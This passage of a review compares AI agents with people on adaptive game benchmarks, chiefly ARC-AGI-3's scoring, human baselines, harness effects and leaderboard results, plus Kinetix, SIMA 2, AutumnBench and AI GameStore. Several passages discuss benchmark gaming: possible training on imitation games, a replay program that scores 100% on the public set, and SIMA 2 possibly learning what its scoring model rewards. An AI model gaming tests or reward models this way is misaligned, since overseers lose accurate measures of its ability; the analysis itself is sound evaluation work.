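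The models needed reasoning to perform well. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels with reasoning switched on and 18% with it off. The team also found that the models' internal states predicted players' brain activity about ten times better than the deep RL agents' internal states did. But the predictions were almost as good after the team removed 90% of the game history. This suggests that models and people represent the current situation similarly, but it provides little evidence about whether they learn similarly.

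People and models can also get similar overall results in other matched games while learning in different ways. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computational model had ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games and the model solved all ten. In a game that required trying combinations of objects, a quarter of the people tested them systematically and did about as well as the model, while 40% made little progress. In a game that required quick planning, the model completed a median of four levels, while people completed a median of zero.

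Dubey's contrast between people and agents has also weakened. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an RL agent helped by a vision-language model, a pretrained model that can interpret pictures. The vision-language model picks out the moments that seem most useful for the agent to learn from. The experimenters changed only the images shown to the vision-language model, making keys look like lava or replacing all objects with abstract textures, and the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. Hiding the objects' meanings made no difference to Dubey's agent because it had no prior knowledge of them, but it can hurt an agent that draws on a pretrained model's knowledge.

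It is less clear whether current models look for rules or rely on statistics, as Kumar's agents did. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available reasoning models on 1,600 new grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees three examples of a grid before and after a change, then has to make the same change to ten new grids. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver that has found the exact rule should get all ten right unless it misapplies the rule.

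The models' internal representations of puzzles clustered by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. The models seem to represent some abstract features of a task, although they don't apply the rules consistently. Correct answers may also rest on the wrong rule, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares both the answers people and models give to similar puzzles and the rules they state.

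None of these newer studies tests a current model on both rule-based boards and statistically matched ones. That test would show more directly whether a model that finds a solution as quickly as people do also uses the kind of rule they use.

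## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games with first-time human players

The ARC Prize Foundation, which had no part in building the agents it tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of 135 hand-made games. It keeps 110 of them hidden and scores every agent against members of the public who were playing the same game for the first time. By contrast, the same team designed AdA's training and probe tasks, and EMPA looked for rules in the language its developers had used to write the games.

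### What a player has to find out

Each game uses a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves. People see the grid as a picture, while models on the official leaderboard read it as text. ARC Prize gave people and models the same list of controls and the same prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win".

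In the public game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Some objects rotate the symbol and others change its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A newcomer knows none of this at first, not even that the symbol matters.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A game therefore resembles one of AdA's episodes, except that each level is a new problem.

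The games described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* use no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the knowledge that helped the players in Dubey's platform game. Players can still expect objects to persist, things to fall or bounce, and some objects to pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

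Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test models through the AI companies' online services, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves another 55 "fully private" games for a competition in which entries run offline. The technical report describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so public and hidden scores are not comparable, even for the same model.

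### The people behind the baseline

The foundation tested people in person at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the games were related to AI. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The participants came from a range of occupations and were not selected for skill at puzzles.

A session lasted 90 minutes, long enough for about nine games. Each person received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, although they could restart the current level. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30 minutes. The foundation discarded the sessions of a few people who had skipped through the games looking for easy ones.

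"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The foundation revised or dropped candidates that fell short, so the 100% is partly a result of how it chose the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. In the results ARC Prize published for each public game, all ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The results for all 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%, even though the public games are the easier ones.

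The launch slogan compared two different measures as if they were the same. Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of the March announcement, reads "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the 0.26% is a model's efficiency score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person's efficiency score on the public games was about 48%.

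The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up earlier, so the baselines for later levels come from fewer and probably better players. When an even number of people completed a level, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle move counts. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two counts.

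The payment may also have raised the human move counts. Testers earned $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took, and they had limited time, so it made sense to press a key and see what happened even when a minute's thought would have saved the move. Neither the testers nor the models were told that moves counted, but the models can reason at length before each one. People trying to save moves might have set a harder baseline.

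### How the score works

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level a player completes, the score is

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the human baseline and a is the player's number of moves. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves. A player who needs 10 scores 100%, one who needs 20 scores 25%, and one who needs 100 scores 1%. Without the square, twice the human number of moves would still earn 50%, which the foundation considered too generous.

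The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Uncompleted levels score zero. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a player who clears the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%, however few moves they make. In a game with six levels, a player who clears the first four at the baseline pace scores 10/21 = 48%. The final score is the average over all games.

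To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that pace earns only 4%. But models must complete levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 because it was slow to understand it never reaches level 3, even if it would have been quick from then on. The rule therefore lowers such a model's score by more than the 4% suggests.

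Squaring the ratio increases the effect of the foundation's switch from the second-best player to the median player as the baseline. In the earlier example, the second-best player needed 12 moves and the median player 20. Under the original baseline, a model as efficient as this typical successful player would have scored (12/20)² = 36% and looked far below human level.

Besides moving the baseline to reduce the effect of luck, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% in April. Under the old limit, a person could easily beat the baseline on almost every level and still finish below 100% because of one bad level. Scores above 100% on other levels can now make up for a bad one.

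As a result, a total of 100% no longer means that a player matched the baseline on every level, although the foundation describes it that way. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first four of five levels and needs 15% more moves than the baseline on the last. Its weighted average is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.76) / 15 = 1.02, which counts as 100%.

The foundation put the effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. The April technical report gives scores between 0.10% and 0.50% for the four models tested at launch, whereas the March announcement gave a single figure of 0.26%, so the foundation probably recalculated the launch scores. All of these scores are under 1%, so models of the time could hardly play the games, whichever baseline is used.

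### Eight months of hidden-set scores

The next table contains only scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes or reasoning, and sends its moves. The foundation's Standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter, introduced in September, also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
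|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June figure comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Most of the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of one score per model, without the harness used. The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. Faisal gives Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score as 81.2%, so its 97.7% score presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

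Scores in the Standard column alone rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so a more generous harness can't explain most of the improvement. But some new models still score low. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

GPT-6 Astra's result on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. On average, the model used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to remain less efficient, solving games only after far more exploration than people need.

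Astra's 96% is a comparison with the median successful player, and some people did much better. The technical report also defines two stricter standards. The "best first-run playthrough" combines the fewest moves any tester needed on each level. The other, similar to the oracle in Alchemy, is an estimate of the fewest moves possible for someone who already knows the rules. The foundation reported Astra's result only against the median, so the figure doesn't show how close Astra came to either standard.

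The offline competition tests how well a small system can do when its developers prepare it for these games. Entries play hidden games with no internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one entry, gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that a competitor called Fields Model came second. Nobody reached the 100% needed for the $700,000 grand prize.

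Tufa Labs had also won an earlier round with a system called The Duck. It ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, wrote code to analyse the game, and dropped its oldest messages when its memory was full. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools made the system worse, and attributed its gains to better models and to letting them see images as well as text. The Frieder system described earlier scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. One of Frieder's two ARC-AGI-3 systems selected for judging switched after six hours to weights trained further with reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

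### What a model may keep between moves

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the same weights when the foundation changed the harness. The dispute over which score counts began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI found that the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and inferences that led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the record of early moves.

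OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that tests like this rarely measure a model alone, because scores also depend on choices about settings that readers don't see.

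The foundation had argued against special harnesses from the start. For an experiment described in its technical report, it hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In bp35, the same model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen games.

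The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had, so the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. People also found bp35 much harder: two of 14 solved it, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

OpenAI's two settings are also a different kind of help, because they contain no advice about grids, games or puzzles and OpenAI uses them for all sorts of work. ARC Prize accepted them in September as a separate condition and now reports both scores. It says the Standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface, which supplies everything needed to solve a game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, to succeed under these conditions.

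The Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison with people, because human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move and keeps only short notes, a limit that the players in the foundation's human baseline didn't face. AdA's results also varied with its memory, so clearing that memory at every step would be a poor way to test its ability to adapt.

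The Standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model chooses what to record. Astra's Standard score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning off. Strangely, its Standard score with reasoning off was 35.2%, twice its score at low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

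### Harnesses that build a model of the game

Other researchers have gone further than keeping a model's reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which the model writes a computer program that predicts what each move will do. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that describes the objects on the grid and the effects of moves.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong, so the model can correct the rules.
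3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a target. These simulated moves cost nothing in the real game.
4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it stops and returns the surprise to the model.

In ls20, for example, a program might predict that the carried symbol will stay orange. If the symbol turns blue, the harness cancels the remaining moves, and the model has to add a rule about colour. The target in step 3 can also be an experiment, such as reaching a position where the model can test an uncertain rule.

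Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. With Schema, it completed every game and used 57% as many moves as humans did across all 183 levels.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games whose human baselines had the most moves. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% with written notes in place of the program, 59.2% without the search, and 52.4% without the check on each move. In one level of the game cn04, the player has to fit pieces together while one of them grows. The version with written notes kept reconsidering how the pieces connect and took 1,219 moves, while the version with a program took 279.

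Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in several harnesses show how much the harness affects its results. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes NVIDIA's harness, and the Codex row covers Zeng and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's programming tool.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it adds | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing beyond visible notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Private reasoning, with summaries of long histories | 38.3% |
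| Codex | Files and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | A memory system and a model of the game in code | 85.1% |
| Schema | A program checked against every past move, plus search | 96.7% |

A harness built without knowledge of a game can't supply its rules, so the model must already have been able to discover most of them. But the programs also do work that human testers had to do in their heads. They can search thousands of possible move sequences before the first real move, and none of these count toward the score.

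The designers of these harnesses could study the public games. To show the danger, the foundation has a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions. Schema doesn't replay solutions, and it improved the results of several models, but it is suited to this kind of game and its 99.2% is a public-set score. Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence of adaptation to unfamiliar games, because it was achieved on the hidden set with a harness that has no special tools.

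### From wrong theories to working notes

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how the two models failed in 160 replays from the spring of 2026. Scores later rose, but at the time both models scored under 1% on the hidden games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

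Most often, a model identified what a control did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip the paint. It never worked out how to use the two actions together to reproduce the pattern, and it scored 0%.

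The models also mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks. Like the people who walked straight to the princess, it had a strong expectation that didn't fit the game.

Winning a level could reinforce a mistaken theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. This theory was false but worked well enough on that level. The second level required the real mechanism, which involves pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept using a version of its old theory and never recovered. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a player has understood the rules, which is one reason to give later levels more weight.

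The two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to a plan. In the game ar25, where pieces move as if reflected in a mirror, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but then went on to consider Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as other possibilities.

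These replays came from harnesses that did not preserve the models' private reasoning, so some apparent failures to build on a discovery may have been failures to remember it. OpenAI made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which seemed confused under the Standard harness but played coherently once its reasoning was preserved. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra also reached 62.7% without its private reasoning being preserved.

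Astra's visible notes look quite different from the earlier models' descriptions. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number after each verb stands for a colour, and the number after "to" is the new length. Other notes in the same game list which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, Astra wrote down the turn, its position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing.

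Notes like these separate the current state of the game from its rules and from the plan, which is roughly what Schema requires of a model. Astra did this without being asked. When the foundation let it run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a program to find routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

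The notes suggest that Astra chooses its moves using explicit rules and not just resemblance to familiar games. They are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because a model may write down a rule but choose its moves in some other way. The foundation also can't see the preserved reasoning in Astra's best runs, which used the Provider Adapter. A matched test like Kumar's would show how much Astra depends on the rules it records.

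### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

A company could train a model on the 25 public games, which the technical report calls task-specific overfitting, or on many invented games in the same style, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. Keeping games hidden protects fairly well against task-specific overfitting but much less against domain-specific overfitting.

The foundation believes something like the second happened to its two earlier benchmarks, both sets of coloured-grid puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the technical report quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the model only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark, yet the model referred to the colours that the benchmark assigns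 to those numbers. The foundation doesn't claim this was deliberate.

Developers have also had plenty of material from ARC-AGI-3. Three games became public in July 2025 for a preview competition, and the full public set followed in March 2026. The foundation has also published 342 step-by-step replays of people playing.

Some evidence suggests that models did not simply learn from the published games. The foundation designed the hidden games to use different mechanisms, so memorised solutions from the public set would help little. Zeng and colleagues also note that models whose training data predates the March release reached as much as 30% in the Standard harness. Apart from the three games in the preview, the published games can hardly explain that part of the rise. But these models could still have practised on invented games, and the cut-off argument doesn't apply to later models such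 as Astra.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests more directly whether models learned the 25 public games in training. A model that had should do clearly worse on new games. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used the foundation's software to write 28 games designed to differ from the public ones, and the researchers kept 25 of these new games. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 43% of levels in the new games and 40% in the public ones. Kimi, from Moonshot AI, solved 28% in both, although a later run through Moonshot's own service gave 27% in the new games and 33% in the public ones, a gap of about one standard error.

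GLM's result is more informative than Kimi's, because the researchers used Kimi's results to choose which games to keep. Neither model does clearly better on the public games than on the new ones. But the models that score close to 100% are not among the two tested, and the new games have no human baseline because no person has played them. The new games also have the same format as ARC-AGI-3, so a model that had practised on thousands of imitations would probably do well on both sets.

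Practice on similar games may therefore explain part of the rise, and only the developers know how much of it their models had. The hidden-set scores would still be accurate, because Astra had to discover the rules of each hidden game during play, just as AdA had to discover which objects react. But they would show that the model can adapt within a family of games it already knew, rather than to unfamiliar games in general. The human testers had not practised on games of this kind for the test, so a model that had would not have been a first-time player in the same sense.

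### The foundation's own limits on the claim

In March, the technical report defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on the private games when seeing them for the first time. By that definition, the leading models have beaten the semi-private set. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and real progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it proves general intelligence. Before any model came close, ARC Prize had said that even a perfect score would not prove it.

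ARC-AGI-3 is limited by its deterministic games, in which the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Because a single well-chosen experiment can settle a question, the benchmark doesn't test how well models learn from unreliable evidence, such as one pull of a lever in the bandit problems. Determinism also suits harnesses like Schema, which require a correct program to reproduce every past observation.

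The games are also closed-ended. Each level has a fixed condition for winning, and the designers made sure a person could meet it within about 20 minutes. A player has to find the goal but never has to decide which of several goals is worth pursuing, or invent something the designers had not planned for. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas and that it is due in the first quarter of 2027.

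## Other environments the agents' trainers did not generate

The games in ARC-AGI-3 all share one simple, turn-based format, so an agent that adapts quickly to them may not adapt quickly to a physics simulation or a commercial video game. Some researchers have trained agents on many tasks and then moved them to environments they had never played. Others have given the same new games to people and general-purpose models.

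### What can be new about an environment

The racing game from the opening section can change in at least five ways, and earlier tests contain an example of each.

| What is new | In the racing game | In a test described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Another track | AdA's new maps |
| Rules | An unknown slipperiness | The reactions between objects in AdA's tasks |
| Goal | Saving fuel instead of time | The types of goal missing from training in XLand-MiniGrid |
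| Controls | Swapped steering keys | The reversed arrow keys in Dubey's platform game |
| Visual style | The same track at night | The plain blocks in Dubey's platform game |

A change calls for adaptation only if the player has to discover something. A driver who can see all of a new track needs only driving skill, but if the driver doesn't know how slippery the road is, they have to test the brakes to find out.

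### New machines in Kinetix

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional world of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated scenes. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red. The agent controls every motor and thruster, so it may control a car in one scene and a hopping leg in the next. The team tested the agent on 74 hand-designed scenes, including a pinball table, a catapult and copies of standard walking robots.

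Each level has a new layout and a new machine. The controls change with the machine, so the same motor command may turn a wheel in one level and bend a knee in another. But the goal and the laws of physics stay the same, and the agent has nothing to discover because it receives the position, speed and mass of every shape and a description of what each motor is attached to. The team therefore gave it no memory. The generator could also have produced the hand-made levels, although the agent did not train on them.

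After 5 billion training steps, the agent solved most of the small levels without practice and some of the medium-sized ones. On the large levels its progress was slow and uneven. Most random scenes are either trivial or impossible, so the team selected training scenes by a measure called learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on a scene. Learnability is 0 if the agent always or never succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Without this selection, an agent trained on large scenes did worse than random play on the large test levels. As with AdA, a huge supply of tasks helped little until the researchers selected among them.

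The team also checked how well the agent could steer unfamiliar machines. They put a machine in the middle of a scene and an unreachable goal above it, then measured whether the machine ended up underneath the goal. The agent did this well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, and slightly less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly built machines, the agent moved in the right direction more often than chance, but much less reliably than with the other three.

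The Kinetix agent has no memory, so it can improve on a level only by retraining. In one level, a car has to move away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained from scratch on that level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent, which had trained on other scenes, reached it about 5% of the time at first and reliably after a little fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues stress that the earlier training made this kind of difference on only 2 of the 74 levels, although fine-tuning the general agent usually beat training from scratch.

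Retraining can also make an agent worse at tasks it has already learned. In a single run, the team trained an agent on small scenes, then on medium ones, then on small ones again, and its scores on the medium test levels fell in the last stage. In-context adaptation avoids this problem because the weights don't change.

### SIMA 2 in games absent from its training

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) tested an agent in environments much further from its training. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a small Gemini model that the team trained on recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning. It sees the screen, follows written instructions, and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, then tested it in Minecraft and in ASKA, a Viking survival game.

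SIMA 2 was already familiar with the keyboard and mouse, and with activities such as gathering wood, crafting tools and fighting, but the visual style, the menus and many of the rules were new to it. Gemini's training data also included a lot of material about Minecraft, so the team regards ASKA, released in June 2024, as the test of an entirely new setting.

In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor managed only two. The agent may have failed most of its attempts in some of those 26 categories, so the result is not a 52% success rate. Training on other games seems to have been essential, because the general knowledge of Gemini models did not give them the skill to control a character. Even in the games SIMA 2 trained on, the same small Gemini model without this training completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro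 completed 7.0%.

For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but not ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, these newcomers succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching a newcomer's, but warns against comparing the scores directly. People were more likely to run out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly.

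The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. This makes the starting points comparable but excludes the human learning that the AdA study set out to measure. If SIMA 2 matched people on the first task but fell far behind them by the fourth, the results would not show it.

SIMA 2 did improve at ASKA, but through further training. One Gemini model set it tasks, another gave videos of its attempts scores from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. A score above 50 counted as success. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

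The same scoring model provided the training signal and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what that model rewards. Other results suggest it also gained real skill. In a separate run, where Gemini chose the practice tasks, the retrained agent got much further through ASKA than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. Similar training in computer-generated city scenes also improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes.

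These gains show that SIMA 2 can learn a new game without human demonstrations. But they come from repeated updates to its weights, and its memory during play is short because it has to respond quickly. The published tests therefore suggest that SIMA 2 performs well at the start and learns slowly afterwards. This is a different ability from AdA's improvement over a few trials.

### Learning in memory across different domains

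Other projects keep the learning in memory and try to widen the range of tasks. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a transformer trained on a vast number of artificial problems. The program that generates these problems randomises both what each action leads to and what earns reward. OmniRL can't rely on familiar objects or physics, so it has to work out the rules and the goal from its own history.

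OmniRL handles only problems with separate, countable situations and actions, which excludes most tasks like those in Kinetix, where positions and speeds vary continuously. *ICR-RL*, by contrast, does no reinforcement learning in advance. It gives records of play to a general-purpose regression model, which predicts numbers from examples and also works with continuous quantities. *Vintix* (2025) and *Vintix II* (2026) are also about in-context reinforcement learning. *Vintix II* uses a decision-pretrained transformer, a network that learns to predict good actions from a record of earlier play.

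*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a more demanding test for language models. A model trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, with several attempts at each task, and is then tested on games such as Mastermind and mazes. The rules, observations and best strategies differ between the two groups, so a strategy memorised from a training game is little help in a test game. If the trained model improves more between its first and last attempts than the original model does, it has learned something general about how to learn.

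### AutumnBench: explore first, answer later

A player can win a game without understanding it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates exploring a world from being tested on it. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including arcade-style games, growing plants and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance.

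The player first explores a world without any reward, for as long as they like, and can reset it at any time. They know which of these tests will follow, but not its details:

- **Prediction:** The player watches a sequence with parts of the grid hidden and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** One of the rules changes during play, and the player has to identify the moment it changed. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing.
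- **Planning:** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given state, without being able to reset the world.

Each world has three tests, making 129 tasks in total. The team recruited 517 people online, and each person attempted five tasks of one type, which gave about 20 attempts per task. The team also tested five reasoning models, each with one attempt per task. People scored 90.2%, while the best of the five models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. The team later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%.

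Warrier and colleagues set the human score for each task at the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, because participants differed widely in effort. The score therefore does not describe a typical participant. On a task scored 0 or 1, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks.

If every player had a 40% chance of solving any given task, the chance that at least five of 20 players would succeed is about 95%, so the group would score about 95%. A model with the same ability and one attempt per task would score 40%.

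This example probably exaggerates the effect, because the models' failures were concentrated in certain worlds. In 12 of the 43 worlds, no model scored anything on any test, and more attempts might not have helped much. But some of the gap between 39.9% and 90.2% must come from the choice of statistic. A fairer comparison would use the average human attempt, or give each model 20 attempts and apply the same percentile.

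The time limits, however, favored the models. The grid changed several times a second while people thought, but models could take as long as they wanted over each step.

Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, but a player pressing buttons at random reached about 40% of the goals within 1,000 steps. It scored 44.2% on prediction, compared with 17% for guessing. Its weakest result was 19.8% on change detection.

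People reset and waited more than the original five models did. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it, as an experimenter would when changing one thing at a time. The models did this much less. Waiting is also useful because it shows what happens when the player does nothing.

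People also saw more of each world's rules in action, an average of 92.5% compared with 69% to 83% for the models. In four of the five models, seeing more of the rules correlated modestly with higher test scores. Warrier and colleagues point out that such correlations can't show whether better exploration would raise a model's score. An experiment could test this by giving a model a record of a person's exploration and comparing its answers with its answers after exploring by itself.

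Better exploration would not fix every failure, since some models noticed that the test contradicted a rule they had inferred but still used the rule in their answer. The team also wrote a program that had the exact rules of every world, and even it did worse than people on all three tests. The program had to cope with chance events and could plan only ten moves ahead. It is therefore a much weaker reference than the ideal observer in Alchemy, and the gap between its score and a player's does not measure how much the player has failed to learn.

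### AI GameStore: two minutes with a popular game

AutumnBench's worlds are deliberately unusual, whereas *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 popular games, chosen from the charts of Apple's App Store and the Steam games shop. A language model wrote a simplified version of each game, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked well. The team published ten of the games and kept 90 private.

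The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten of the games for two minutes. They also tested seven models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models couldn't respond fast enough for live play, so the game paused every second while the model chose its actions for the next second. They gave the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes.

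The researchers expressed a model's score on each game as a percentage of the median human score. They raised any result below 1% to 1%, then took the geometric mean over all the games, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 8.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 7.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.5%.

A geometric mean gives failures a lot of weight. With the team's minimum score of 1, a model that matched people on two-thirds of the games and scored nothing on the rest would have an ordinary average of 67 but a geometric mean of only 22. With a minimum of 0.1, its geometric mean would be 10. So GPT-5.2's score of 8.3 doesn't mean that it reached 8.3% of the human score on a typical game.

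On 30–40% of the games, models made almost no progress and scored below 1. On most of the others they scored between 10 and 30, although they beat the median person on a few easy games. The gap between models and people is large whichever average is used, especially since many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

The team rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities. The average was only 0.52 for world-model learning, which means working out rules that the description leaves out. In most of the games, players therefore apply rules they have already read, so a low score could come from poor vision, planning or control rather than slow adaptation.

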